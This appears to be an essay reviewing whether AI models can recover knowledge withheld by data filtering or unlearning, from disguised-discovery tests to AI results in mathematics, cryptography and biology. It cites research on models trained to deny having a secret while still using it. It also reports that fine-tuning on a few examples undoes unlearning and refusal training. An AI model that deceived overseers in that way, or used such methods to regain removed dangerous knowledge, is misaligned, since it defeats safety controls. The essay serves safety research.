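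Leaks and modern judges can make a model look more inventive than it is, while bad scans and small size can hide what a better model could do. In *Chronologic* (2026), talkie scored between 20 and 23 percent on questions of knowledge about the past, compared with 98 percent for Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash and 94 percent for Kimi K3, a Chinese model. Tests of a model with so little knowledge of its own period can't show what a strong reasoner could derive from that period's science.

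Levine and colleagues planned to release a much larger model, comparable to OpenAI's GPT-3 of 2020, in the summer of 2026. They do not appear to have done so by early December.

### Hiding the names instead of the data

Researchers can avoid the weakness of old-text models by giving a capable modern model a disguised problem. A workshop version of AInstein, by Mishra, Sahu and colleagues, turned landmark discoveries into puzzles without their technical vocabulary. The model has still been trained on those discoveries, so a correct answer counts as reasoning only if the disguise prevents the model from recalling them.

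*Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) describes a test in which a model with 20 billion weights saw two competing explanations and had to pick the one that reinterpreted the existing evidence. Three of the five cases came from the history of science and two were invented. The model was right 87 percent of the time with the names left in, but only 48 percent of the time, no better than chance, when they were replaced. Its score didn't drop on Einstein's account of moving bodies against Hendrik Lorentz's older theory of the aether, where it scored 100 percent with or without names. That case may be unusually easy to judge on its merits, but it is also one of the most frequently retold episodes in physics, and the model could easily have recognised it without the names. The test can't settle which explanation is right, with only 12 trials for each case and condition, but the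 possibility of recognition makes relativity a risky test of discovery even when it is disguised.

The full version, *AInstein* (2025), uses less famous material. Mishra and colleagues had a model restate the problem from each abstract of 1,214 papers accepted at a major machine-learning conference in 2025, leaving out the solution. Another model, without web search or extra training, then proposed a solution and revised it in response to criticism. An AI judge decided whether the proposal would solve the problem and whether it matched the published method.

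The best model produced a successful proposal for more than 70 percent of the problems, but matched the published solution at most 19 percent of the time. In one match, two models independently proposed the published idea of moving a memory system for hierarchical data into a curved, "hyperbolic" space. The models did worse when the solution came from a different field. One paper had sped up AI agents with a technique from computer processors, which start a likely next step before they know they will need it. Both models instead suggested routine improvements, such as storing earlier results.

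Mishra and colleagues read the gap between the two figures as a sign of real problem-solving, since a model that only remembered the papers would have matched them more often. That is a fair argument. Counting only exact matches could also understate the recovery of withheld knowledge, because someone who wants a result may accept any method that achieves it. But nobody built or ran the proposals, so "successful" means that a judge found them convincing on paper. Twenty human experts, working on a separate set of newer papers, also tended to prefer the models' solutions to the published ones, though they agreed with each other only modestly. Some of the 2025 papers may also have been online before the models' training ended. The true rate of independent recovery could be well above or below 19 percent.

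*InquiTree* (2026) takes a related approach that doesn't require disguising the test material. It compares a model's performance on papers published before and after its training cutoff. This lets researchers test a model with its full capabilities, although a few of the cutoff dates are estimates because some developers don't publish them. The agents did worse on the newer papers, which *InquiTree* presents as evidence against treating language models as autonomous scientists. That conclusion is already dated, since frontier models have since proved long-standing conjectures in mathematics. The design is still useful, but it can only cover papers published in the past few months, and few of those are comparable to general relativity.

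### What a fair test would need

A convincing version of Hassabis's test would need a much stronger model than any researchers have yet trained on old text. Levine and colleagues estimate that they could collect well over a trillion tokens of text from before 1931, enough for a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT. A 1911 cutoff would leave less. Adding other languages would help, and is essential for this subject because Einstein and Riemann wrote in German and talkie's data are mostly English. Developers might also strengthen a model's general reasoning with mathematics exercises, provided they checked that these contained no later physics.

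The prompt would need as much care as the training data. Einstein had to decide which puzzles mattered, and an experimenter who gives the model Mercury's orbit and asks for a new theory of gravity has already made much of that decision for it. A fairer prompt would list the open problems of 1911 as scientists then saw them, including Mercury's orbit but also the unexplained motions of the Moon and of Encke's comet, which turned out to have nothing to do with relativity. The experimenters should also report how many attempts the model made, since one good answer among ten thousand means little unless the model itself can pick it out.

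General relativity makes numerical predictions, so the experimenters could check a model's answer without relying on a judge's impression. Mercury's drift is a weak check, since astronomers had already measured it and a model could adjust a wrong theory until it fitted. The bending of starlight is a better one. Einstein's 1911 calculation gave only about half the correct value, and the full figure of 1.75 arcseconds appeared in 1915. A model might have copied the smaller value from its training text, but it would have to go beyond that text to derive the larger one. The experimenters could then repeat the test with a false figure for Mercury's drift. If the model still arrived at Einstein's equations and claimed that they fitted the data, it would almost certainly be remembering them.

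## New results in mathematics, cryptography and biology

In the second half of 2026, AI systems made enough discoveries to give some idea of what reasoning can achieve when no source contains the answer. A model can't remember an answer that nobody had found, so these discoveries avoid the main weakness of tests built on disguised science. They also come from far stronger systems than the small models trained on old text.

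### The Riemann hypothesis

A standard formula estimates how many prime numbers lie below any given number. For one million it gives about 78,628, while the true count is 78,498. The Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, implies a strict limit on the estimate's error, which is about 550 at one million. Counting primes can never prove the hypothesis, because it covers every number, however large. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) gives the formal version, which is that all the points where a function called zeta equals zero, apart from some trivial ones, lie on a single line.

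On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis he had found with Claude. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge chose the direction of the work, starting with an easier setting and then moving to one in which he hoped to combine two ideas. He says Claude made an essential suggestion in the later stages. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes him as writing that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". The work took months. It shows what an expert and a model can achieve together, but nobody has measured how much of the proof Claude would have found alone.

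In August 2026 Anthropic reported that an unreleased version of Claude had tried and failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis, but had made progress on a related problem. Mathematicians had previously proved that at least 41.6 percent of the zeta function's zeros lie on the critical line, and Claude raised this to 67.2 percent. This was a big advance, though it extended earlier mathematicians' ideas and left about a third of the zeros unaccounted for.

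Alpöge published the full proof as about 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, with a four-page note and no paper. He said that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages, but nobody has to read them to know that the proof is correct. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, lists four questions that the mathematician Kevin Buzzard had posted eight days earlier: whether the formal statement means what mathematicians mean by the hypothesis, whether the code compiles, whether it proves that statement, and whether it depends on a bug in Lean's kernel, the small program that does the checking. People need to compare only the formal statement, which is short, with the mathematics they know. The Lean and Mathlib communities, which maintain the language and its main library, certified the proof the next day. A version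 of 76,000 lines followed on 25 November, and Michael Rubinstein confirmed it in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

On the day of Alpöge's release, the mathematician Ravi Vakil posted Alessandro Masullo's 940-page draft proof of the same hypothesis. It was written by hand in ordinary mathematical prose, without a formal version that a computer could check. Within hours, readers using AI models reported problems in it.

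### Four thousand problems, one prompt each

OpenAI's October 2026 release is better evidence of what a model can do with little human help. Mowshowitz reports in *New Math from OpenAI* (2026) that the company gave an unreleased model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), OpenAI then posted 722 manuscripts with solutions or progress on 372 of the problems. That is about 9 percent, counting partial results.

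OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts a day after releasing them because of a sign error, according to Retraction Watch. About 45 percent of the papers came with proof code that a computer can check, according to the Xena Project's *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). Mathematicians have to check the others by reading them.

The 9 percent figure doesn't directly show how well a model could recover withheld knowledge. The problems in a withheld subject may be easier, because people have already solved them all, whereas mathematicians had tried and failed to solve many of OpenAI's. But the model received each of OpenAI's problems as a precise question, while a model that has to rebuild a whole subject may fail to identify the right questions.

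### An attack that no document described

Cryptography is closer to what worries developers, since they might want to withhold knowledge of new ways to break a security system. HAWK is a digital signature scheme, a method for confirming who sent a message and that nobody has altered it. An international team that included researchers in Leiden designed it to withstand quantum computers, according to Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026). The US standards institute, NIST, was considering it as a standard, and it had survived two rounds of expert review over two years.

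Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reported that Claude Mythos Preview, then an unreleased model, had found a much faster attack on HAWK. HAWK's security depends on a lattice, a regular grid of points in many dimensions. A grid can have symmetries, just as a sheet of squared paper looks the same after a quarter turn. Earlier researchers had proved that anyone who could efficiently find a certain kind of symmetry in such a lattice could use it for an attack. They had not settled whether HAWK's lattice had a symmetry of this kind that could be found efficiently, and Claude found one.

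The attack effectively halves the strength of a HAWK key. The expected work to break the smallest version, HAWK-256, fell from 2⁶⁴ steps to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. The Hacker News (2026) gives the running time as about three hours and 42 minutes on one large server. Larger keys are still impractical to break, and nobody was using HAWK to protect real systems. Its designers withdrew it the day after the announcement, according to PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (2026).

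Finding, developing and verifying the attack took about 60 hours and cost roughly $100,000 in computing. Several copies of the model worked together, using mathematical software and starting with a long review of published cryptographic research. One copy dismissed the key idea as infeasible, but another kept working on it until it succeeded. The specialist knowledge came from the model and the published research, since the one human researcher knew theoretical computer science but was not an expert on lattices, and mostly gave advice on project management, such as how to keep track of ideas.

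Data filtering can remove only what somebody has written down, and no document describing this attack existed. To prevent the discovery, a developer would have had to remove some of the research that led up to it from the training data, and also keep the model from reading that research while it worked.

Anthropic's other main result shows that a model may not search for an answer until someone pushes it to. The company asked Claude to improve on the best known attack against a version of AES, the most widely used cipher for encrypting data, weakened from ten rounds of scrambling to seven. At first Claude made no serious attempt, writing that researchers had studied the cipher too thoroughly for anything easy to remain. A researcher told it that models tend to give up on such problems and need a good deal of prompting, and over the following days steered it back several times from easier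 targets. Claude then found an attack 200 to 800 times faster than the previous best. The researcher contributed no cryptography and only insisted that the problem was worth the effort. Anyone trying to recover a withheld skill could push a model in the same way, and would already know that an answer exists.

### A repeating pattern in viral DNA

In biology, Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* announced in September 2026 that Claude, with "only high-level direction" from the company's scientists, had found an unfamiliar group of genes. Reasoning alone could not have produced this discovery, because it depended on what is in the DNA of certain viruses. Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues describe the search in *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*. They wanted to know whether a language model could notice oddities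 that ordinary software misses because nobody has programmed it to look for them.

The agents received one instruction, to find new systems built around reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. Constantin (2026) reports in *Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown* that they worked without human input for 21.5 hours, over 949 sessions, on a database of 1.9 billion groups of related proteins. One agent carried out each task while another reviewed it. The agents scored 3,564 candidates and sent 19 reports to the human scientists. The main find came when an agent took a detour from its task to read the raw DNA next to an unusual enzyme. It remarked that it could see a repeating pattern "by eye", then counted the repeats and searched the literature for anything similar.

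The repeats resemble those of CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that scientists turned into a tool for editing genes. In CRISPR, the spaces between repeats store short sequences that direct an enzyme to its target. Anthropic's scientists found that the virus copies the new array into separate short RNAs. They have not shown that the enzyme is active, or that it works on those RNAs. As of mid-October, nobody knew what the system does.

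Whether the pattern was new is also uncertain. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did his doctorate at the University of Copenhagen, says his unpublished research had already described it. He had kept drafts of his dissertation and analyses of these systems in a private Claude account, according to Recul's *Claude found a viral DNA pattern; who found it first?* (2026). He does not accuse Anthropic of taking them, and thinks it more likely that the search relied on more existing knowledge and human direction than the company suggested. According to The New York Times, Anthropic said that it had not trained Claude on users' conversations and that its biology team cannot see them. Outsiders can't compare the two findings while Mestre's work is unpublished.

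If Anthropic is right that the two groups found the pattern separately, only the credit is in dispute, and Mestre's claim does little to weaken the evidence about the model. If Mestre's notes somehow reached the model or the people who instructed it, the discovery is not evidence of independent recovery. The dispute also shows that a model may have been exposed to a result before it was published, so using new discoveries as tests does not always rule out memorised answers.

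Other biologists objected to the word "discovery". *Biologists Push Back on Anthropic's Claim* (2026) reports the view that spotting an odd cluster of genes is often the easy part and finding out what it does is the harder part. Ilya Finkelstein of the University of Texas at Austin told reporters that such systems do well at "grunt work when orchestrated by experts", and pointed out that four of the six scientists behind the paper are senior molecular biologists. These objections to the announcement are fair, but a withheld fact may also be one that a patient reader could find in raw data. Deleting the papers that state such a fact does little good if a model can search the database they drew on.

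### What a cheap check is worth

Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* observes that most recent AI discoveries have come in areas where "verification is relatively fast". A system that can quickly test its own guesses can succeed even if nearly all of them are wrong, and it can stop when one passes. It can also check single steps, so that it catches early mistakes before building on them.

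The same model produced both cryptographic results, but one is much easier to check than the other. The HAWK attack can be run in full, so a sceptic can generate a random key and see within hours whether the program recovers it. Nobody can run the attack on seven-round AES, because it requires the encryptions of 2¹⁰⁵ chosen messages. Claude took a week to find that attack, and two researchers then took nearly a month to become confident that it was correct. At that rate they would need about 80 years to check a thousand candidates. They were not cryptographers, and experts would presumably have been quicker, but not by enough to make it practical to guess attacks blindly and check each one. Cryptography Engineering (2026), a specialist blog, also described the two results as very different in quality.

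Running an attack proves less than a formal proof does. A successful run on HAWK-256 shows that the method works at that size, but the estimates for larger keys still depend on mathematical analysis. Lean's certificate, by contrast, covers every case of the Riemann hypothesis.

A laboratory experiment is slower, and it helps only if the scientists know what to measure. Anthropic had Claude design proteins to attach to 15 chosen targets, and reported success against 14 of them. Two outside laboratories did the testing, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude designed working protein binders*. Such tests still take weeks, but they answer a clear question, which is whether a protein binds to its target. Scientists don't yet know which function to test for in the repeating viral DNA, so many more guesses from Claude would do little to help them.

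Whether a model could recover a withheld skill therefore depends partly on how easily success can be checked. Software exploitation resembles the HAWK case, since anyone can run an exploit and see whether it works. The Livermore physicists were closer to the AES case, because they couldn't tell how far to trust their own calculations.

### A missing answer and a missing field

In each of these discoveries, the model lacked one answer but had nearly all the related knowledge. According to Torres, the number theorist Filippo Nuccio remarked that the Riemann proof draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years. The HAWK attack started from a published theorem about what a symmetry would make possible. The AES result extended a long series of papers that used the same general technique, and biologists had already identified the enzyme beside the viral repeats.

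Developers who filter training data thoroughly remove a whole field rather than a single answer, including the earlier results, the methods, the data and the terms specialists use to state their problems. None of the 2026 discoveries shows that a model can rebuild a field, which would take many discoveries in a row, each depending on the last.

A model may still be able to rebuild a withheld subject that takes many steps if it can easily check each one. Suppose that the subject takes ten steps, and that each attempt at a step has one chance in ten of being right. A model that can't check its work has one chance in ten billion of getting all ten steps right in a single pass. A model that can check each step before going on needs about ten attempts for each step, or about 100 altogether.

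The calculation assumes that a model which fails at a step can try again with the same chance of success, and that the ten steps are known in advance. The second assumption is doubtful. Mathematicians had already stated OpenAI's 4,000 problems, and NIST had published HAWK and invited people to attack it. Someone trying to recover a missing field has no list of intermediate problems. They can tell the model what the final result should do, but probably not which problems to solve on the way. Even the Livermore physicists, who had a library, counted finding the right questions as a major part of their work.

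How much a filter removes depends on how broadly the developer defines the field, and a broad definition can remove knowledge the developer wants the model to have. The mathematics of lattices is useful for attacking HAWK, but it also underlies ML-KEM and ML-DSA, two standards NIST has adopted to protect communications against quantum computers. A model that had never encountered it would be poor at attacking such systems and of little help in building them. A developer who kept this mathematics and removed only the literature on attacks would withhold more than a single answer but less than a whole field. To find out how much missing knowledge a strong model can make up for, researchers could remove the theorem about symmetries first, then the wider research on breaking lattice schemes, and record how much the attack's time and cost rise each time from 60 hours and $100,000. They would also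 have to stop the model from looking up the removed material, since the copies of Claude that broke HAWK could look up whatever their training had left out.

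## Facts inferred from hints scattered through training data

A developer who deleted the theorem behind the HAWK attack from a model's training data would probably leave traces of it. Later papers may apply the result without stating it, and a filter that looks for statements of the theorem will miss those papers. The model would need out-of-context reasoning to infer the theorem from these traces.

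Evans (2026), in *Out-of-Context Reasoning in LLMs*, defines out-of-context reasoning as a model reaching a conclusion that takes real reasoning without the steps appearing in its context window, the text it has available when it answers. The steps happen during training or inside the network as it produces the answer. This definition also covers a model that combines two memorised facts without writing out the steps.

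*Connecting the Dots* (Treutlein, Choi and colleagues, 2024), the founding experiment on scattered hints, used a narrower definition. The experiment starts with a hidden piece of information, *z*, such as the identity of a city. The training documents all depend on *z*, but none states it. After training, the model answers questions that also depend on *z* but look different from the training documents, with none of those documents in its prompt. If it answers better than it could without *z*, it must have inferred *z* during training.

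### A city with a number for a name

In the best known of the experiment's five tasks, the researchers hid the names of cities. They gave Paris a label such as "City 50337" and fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 to predict the distance between City 50337 and other cities, which kept their real names. Then they asked the model what City 50337 was.

In principle, three distances are enough to locate a city. If City 50337 is about 6,000 km from both Toronto and Kinshasa, it lies on a circle of that radius around each city. The two circles cross at only two points, Paris and a spot in the Atlantic north of Brazil. The distance to Delhi tells the two apart, because it is about 6,600 km from Paris but about 12,300 km from the point in the ocean.

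The researchers made the task harder by adding a random error of up to 200 km to each distance and then rounding it. This turns each circle into a band roughly 500 km wide. London is about 340 km from Paris, so three bands could easily contain both. The researchers also left out every known city within 2,000 km, so that no nearby city would reveal the answer. But they supplied distances to 500 cities, and the area where that many bands overlap is small.

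A person could find the city by marking all the distances on a globe and looking for the overlap. The model was trained on the distances in separate documents, each of which changed its weights slightly, and it had to rely on whatever its earlier training had taught it about the positions of Toronto and Kinshasa. The fine-tuning rewarded it for predicting distances, never for naming the city. When the researchers asked for the name, the model had to answer without writing out any working.

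Ten fine-tuned versions of GPT-3.5 named the right hidden city 56 percent of the time on average. There were five cities (Paris, São Paulo, Tokyo, New York and Lagos), so a model that had learned the list but not which label belonged to which city would have scored 20 percent. The models could also use what they had inferred. When asked to pick a typical local food from five options, with the wrong ones taken from nearby countries, they gave the right answer a probability of 57 percent. GPT-4 did much better than GPT-3.5 on such questions.

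The setup gave the models more help than the usual summary of the experiment suggests. About half of the training examples were about compass directions, not distances. Every example also included an instruction saying that the numbers stood for real cities, so the models did not have to work out that there was something to identify. The hidden cities were also all famous. When the researchers tried Ankara, GPT-3.5 answered Istanbul, even though its training data included distances to nearby Turkish cities. The models were evidently combining the distances with a strong bias toward well-known cities, which would make it harder to recover an obscure technical fact.

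### Coins, functions and failures

In the coin task, each training example gave the result of a single flip. Telling a coin that lands heads 70 percent of the time from one that lands heads 80 percent of the time, with 90 percent accuracy, takes at least 122 flips, so the models had to pool evidence from many documents. All of them favored the answer "80 percent", but those trained on an 80 percent coin favored it more strongly. By comparing how strongly the models favored it, the researchers could tell which coin a model had trained on for 22 of 24 GPT-3.5 models and all eight GPT-4 models. A user who asked one of these models directly would have learned little, even though the information was in its weights.

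The function task gave the model individual input-output pairs from arithmetic rules with meaningless names. GPT-3.5 could write many of the simple rules in Python, including "add 883", and could work backwards from an output to the input. The results were erratic, though. It correctly defined "subtract 1" about 65 percent of the time but showed no sign of having learned "add 5", often answering "add 2" or "add 3" instead. It also struggled with rules that multiply and then add.

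Another task hid a set of variables, each equal to 0 or 1, and the examples revealed only whether the sum of a few of them was odd or even. GPT-3.5 gave the correct values a probability of 80 percent on average, and Meta's Llama 3 produced similar results. In the remaining task, the only one without labels, each example applied one of two unnamed rules to three numbers, and the model later had to pick out the two rules from a list. GPT-3.5 beat the baseline but did poorly. Hints in ordinary text rarely share a label either, so this result is reassuring for developers trying to keep knowledge out of a model.

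When they announced the work, Treutlein and colleagues thought the models of 2024 were unlikely to make dangerous inferences of this kind, because the test problems were simple and the results brittle. They expected the ability to improve with model size.

### Inference or association

One reader of the announcement proposed a simpler explanation. A model that has read about Paris already has an internal representation of it, so fine-tuning only has to connect the new label, City 50337, to that representation. Everything the model then says about the city comes from its earlier training, and the reader doubted that this counted as reasoning.

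Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, found support for much of this account. They repeated the city and function tasks on Gemma 3, a Google model with 12 billion weights. Fine-tuning had often done little more than add a steering vector, a fixed list of numbers that pushes the model's internal activity in one direction. Training such vectors directly worked at least as well. The results also depended heavily on which layers were fine-tuned. Adjusting every layer produced almost no inference on either task, while adjusting one well-chosen layer worked well for functions and to some extent for cities. An experiment may therefore fail to find out-of-context reasoning only because the model was trained in the wrong way.

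If this explanation is right, the city experiment shows that a model can restore a missing link to a concept it already has, but not that it can restore a missing concept. If the developers of GPT-3.5 had deleted everything about Paris, the model would have had no concept to connect the label to. However, many facts that a developer might withhold are unfamiliar combinations of familiar things. The same reader pointed out that language models can easily represent combinations that appear nowhere in their training data, such as Gandalf as a Martian pirate.

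There is little evidence for another reader's worry that inferred concepts could build on one another until a model had many ideas that nobody had ever written down. When GPT-3.5 had to apply one inferred function to the result of another, it beat the baseline by only 6 percent, even though the researchers had trained it on similar combinations of other functions.

### Inferred traits and secrets

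Models can also infer things about themselves. Wang, Engels and colleagues repeated an experiment in which a model was trained on examples of choices between two options. The choice was always the riskier option, or always the safer one, but the options weren't labeled as risky or safe. Afterwards, the model could identify itself as risk-seeking or cautious. No single choice was alarming, so a filter that checked each example separately would probably not have removed any of them.

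Filtering may also fail for reasons unrelated to inference. Language Log's *Like learning physics by watching Einstein do yoga* quotes a study of "subliminal learning", in which one model picks up a trait from data that another model generated, even after researchers remove every reference to the trait. The effect disappears when the two models have different base models. A different model should still be able to use any clues that a reader could piece together from the data, so subliminal learning is probably a separate process from inference.

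Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, found that the strength of a trait in the subject a model was trained on predicts fairly well how strongly the trait appears in other subjects. The relationship is similar in the Qwen and Llama model families. Their main example is unsafe behaviour, which is a tendency rather than a fact, so the finding provides little evidence about withheld scientific knowledge.

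In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) taught models secrets that the training data never stated. They fine-tuned Gemma 2, with 9 billion weights, on 300 conversations in which an assistant gave hints about a word such as "gold" without using it. When they asked the model for a hint about a word of its choice, it hinted at the secret word about as reliably as a model that had the word in its prompt. In another version, they fine-tuned the model on 500 answers to personal questions, all suited to a user of one gender, and it learned to assume that gender.

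The researchers also trained these models to deny having a secret, and the models did so while still using it. Asking a model whether it has withheld knowledge is therefore a poor test. It is better to set a task that requires the knowledge, as Cywiński and colleagues did to confirm that their models had learned the secrets.

### When the remaining facts imply the missing one

Some documents together imply a fact instead of only hinting at it. If A and B together imply C, a developer who wants to remove C must also remove A or B. Shaki, La Malfa and colleagues, in *Out-of-Context Reasoning in Large Language Models*, study the simplest cases, in which *a* < *b* and *b* < *c* appear only in the training data and the model must judge whether *a* < *c*. They report that performance changes with the complexity of the task. Even if the model fails to make the deduction, a user can ask it for A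 and B and infer C.

Wu, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models*, measured how much other information a model must lose before a removed fact can no longer be deduced. They invented 100 people with 400 family relationships and 300 biographical details, fine-tuned four models on them, and wrote 48 rules for deducing one relationship from others. They call a fact "deeply" unlearned only if it can't be deduced with these rules from what the model retains.

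In one example, a developer wants to remove from a model the fact that Camila Flores has a child called Wyatt Ross. The model also has the facts that Wyatt's father is Xavier Ross and that Camila's husband is Xavier Ross. In this simplified world, a man's children are also his wife's, so the developer must remove one of those two facts too. If the developer removes the marriage, they must also remove the equivalent statement that Xavier's wife is Camila, along with any statement that Wyatt's mother is Camila. If Wyatt has a sister called Nora, the developer must also remove either the fact that Nora is Camila's child or the fact that Nora is Wyatt's sister. Each of these may in turn follow from other facts about the family.

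Removing a single fact from this small world can require removing more than ten, because it can be deduced from others. Wu and colleagues tested four unlearning methods on 55 facts, one at a time. For each target fact, they looked for minimal sets of facts to remove, meaning sets that prevent the deduction only if every fact in them is removed. They scored each method against the set it came closest to removing. No method that removed at least 80 percent of such a set also kept at least 80 percent of everything else; the best kept 77 percent. These scores understate the difficulty, because the target may still be deducible when a fifth of the set remains.

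Most of the damage was to knowledge closely related to the target. Gradient ascent, which reverses ordinary training to make a model less likely to produce a fact, left the two larger models with more than 80 percent of the biographical details but only about 60 percent of the family relationships. A developer who removes a dangerous result in virology can likewise expect to lose more virology than history.

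Real facts often support a conclusion without proving it. In *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, Wei, Niu and colleagues (2025) give the example of a model that has lost the fact that Mount Fuji is a volcano but retains the facts that the mountain has a crater at its summit and that volcanic activity forms craters. They took facts from an encyclopedic database and removed them from two models with 7 and 8 billion weights. When they counted related facts that the models still had, measured forgetting fell by at least 20 percent in most cases.

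In that study, a separate, stronger model made the inferences, using only facts that the unlearned model retained. The result is a good measure of what a capable user could piece together, but not of what the unlearned model would conclude by itself. Some of the inferences were guesses. In one, the stronger model concluded that an architecture firm had created a building in Toronto because the firm was known for its connection with the building's owner. The conclusion was correct, but a company connected with one architecture firm often owns buildings by others.

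In *Making LLMs Truly Forget*, Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026) tried to prevent this kind of inference without removing every supporting fact. They used models with 27 and 31 billion weights and relationships from the Harry Potter novels. A model that has lost the fact that Ron and Ginny Weasley are siblings, for example, can recover it from the names of their parents. The researchers searched for chains of facts like this one. Removing any one fact breaks a chain, so they looked for the smallest set of facts whose removal would break every chain they had found.

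Removing all the supporting facts from the larger model, Gemma 4, by gradient ascent gave a perfect forgetting score of 1.00 but reduced its score on a reasoning test from 81 percent to zero. Removing only the set that did the least damage left the reasoning score at 70 percent, but the forgetting score was 0.69, not far above the 0.55 from removing the target facts alone.

The method can also break only the chains that its search finds. In Gemma 4 the search found 1,376 valid chains, while a search that used a prepared map of the characters' relationships found 2,794. Nobody has a comparable map of a working science. The method became less effective as the list of target facts grew. On the other model, Qwen3.5, the average forgetting score fell from 0.99 for 50 facts to 0.73 for 200. *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (2026) also points out that a model may retain a fact under an alias or an equivalent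 description.

These studies all tried to remove facts that a model had already learned. Glarou and Jaggi (2026) report in *DETER* that filtering withstands later fine-tuning better than unlearning does. But filtering out a fact doesn't prevent a model from deducing it. If a filter deletes C but leaves A and B, which together imply C, the model still learns both premises.

### From planted hints to a filtered corpus

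The hints in these experiments were far denser than those a filter would leave behind. Each hidden city had 5,045 training examples, and the fine-tuning data contained only these examples. Cywiński and colleagues mixed their hints with ten times as many unrelated conversations, and the models still learned the secrets, which is some evidence that hints don't have to fill the training data. But a filtered web corpus might contain only a few dozen hints among billions of documents.

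Training also puts little pressure on a model to infer a fact that affects only a few documents. A model that has to predict thousands of distances from City 50337 makes smaller errors if it represents the city as Paris. A withheld fact that would improve the prediction of only thirty sentences has far less effect on training. Those sentences will also word the fact differently, and some will be wrong. The wrong ones may matter less than expected. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) cites experiments in which models learned more from sources that their other training data had shown to be reliable.

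Treutlein and colleagues argued that the amount of irrelevant material in ordinary training data should make inference harder, but that the data's variety might help a model to generalise. Their experiments can't settle this, because they used only fine-tuning on specially prepared data.

Even if models rarely make such inferences during training, they may be able to make them later. *Connecting the Dots* did not let its models reason step by step, whereas current models routinely write out long reasoning before they answer. A model could list the hints in response to a suitable question and then infer what they imply, provided the hints were common enough in training for the model to have memorized them. Tests that forbid written reasoning therefore probably underestimate how much a filtered model can recover.

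After only ten flips, however, even a perfect reasoner would correctly tell the 70 percent coin from the 80 percent coin about 65 percent of the time. Experimental measurements are often similarly hard to infer, because many values are plausible and a few indirect mentions rule out little. A developer who removes the measurements and most of the documents that depend on them can therefore expect some protection, even against a much stronger model. Facts that follow from a few exact statements, as a city's position follows from three distances, are much harder to withhold.

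## Knowledge removed or filtered out, and how fast models relearn it

Anyone with a copy of a model's weights can fine-tune it on text about a missing subject, rather than hope it infers the missing facts. Many developers publish their models' weights, and they cannot then recall the copies or see how people use them. For these open-weight models, relearning is the most direct way to gain a withheld ability. It is also the easiest to measure, because researchers can count how much text a restricted model needs to match an unrestricted one.

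Such counts allow a comparison between unlearning and data filtering. Unlearning is much cheaper for the developer because it starts from a finished model, while filtering requires training a new one from scratch. *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (Deeb and Roger, 2024) dismissed filtering as impractical for datasets as large as those behind modern models, which made it important to know whether unlearning worked.

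### Unlearned facts that came back

Deeb and Roger asked whether unlearning removes a fact from the weights or only makes it harder to reach, and they defined removal strictly. For example, the World Health Organization was founded in 1948. If a method has removed that date from a model, the weights should look the same, apart from random variation, as they would if the right answer were 1949. Any predictable difference means the weights still contain a trace of the answer.

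Researchers tested indirectly whether unlearned facts remain in a model's weights. They collected largely unrelated facts, such as the years of major twentieth-century events, and applied unlearning to all of them. Then they fine-tuned the model on four-fifths of the facts and tested it on the remaining fifth. The year of one event doesn't reveal the year of another, so the fine-tuning could not have taught the model the test answers. If the model still answered correctly, those facts had remained in its weights after unlearning.

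The researchers tried three unlearning methods on the 8-billion-weight version of Meta's Llama 3. The first reverses ordinary training on the target facts while continuing it on everything else. The second, called RMU, scrambles the model's internal activity whenever it processes text about the target subject. The third trains the model on wrong answers. After fine-tuning on 628 questions, the unlearned models recovered at least 88 percent of the accuracy the original model had after the same fine-tuning. The model relearned the years even when the researchers applied RMU so strongly that its accuracy on material it was supposed to keep fell to 25 percent.

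Deeb and Roger invented people with random birthdays to check that the fine-tuning wasn't itself teaching the model the test answers. They took a model that had never encountered these people and fine-tuned it on four-fifths of the birthdays. It got at most 31.2 percent of the others right, which is not much better than guessing.

When a model had learned the birthdays through fine-tuning instead of pretraining, two of the three unlearning methods worked far better, and less than 35 percent of the accuracy returned. Facts that a model has learned recently seem easier to remove. In the experiments on "deep" unlearning, models also learned about the invented families through fine-tuning, so real knowledge may be even harder to remove than those experiments suggest.

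In *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024) ran a similar check on proxy knowledge, using 1,273 multiple-choice questions from WMDP, a test of biology that is close to dangerous subjects. A model with 7 billion weights scored 64.4 percent before unlearning with RMU and 29.9 percent afterward, close to the 25 percent expected from guessing. Fine-tuning the unlearned model on ten examples from a collection that left out the target subject raised its score to 61.6 percent. That is about 400 more correct answers, which ten passages about something else can't have supplied. Another technique brought the score to 64.7 percent without changing any weights, so the knowledge must have still been in the model after unlearning.

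A model that had only been trained to refuse such questions recovered about as easily, reaching 57.0 percent after the same ten examples. This kind of unlearning therefore gave about the same protection against misuse as training a model to refuse.

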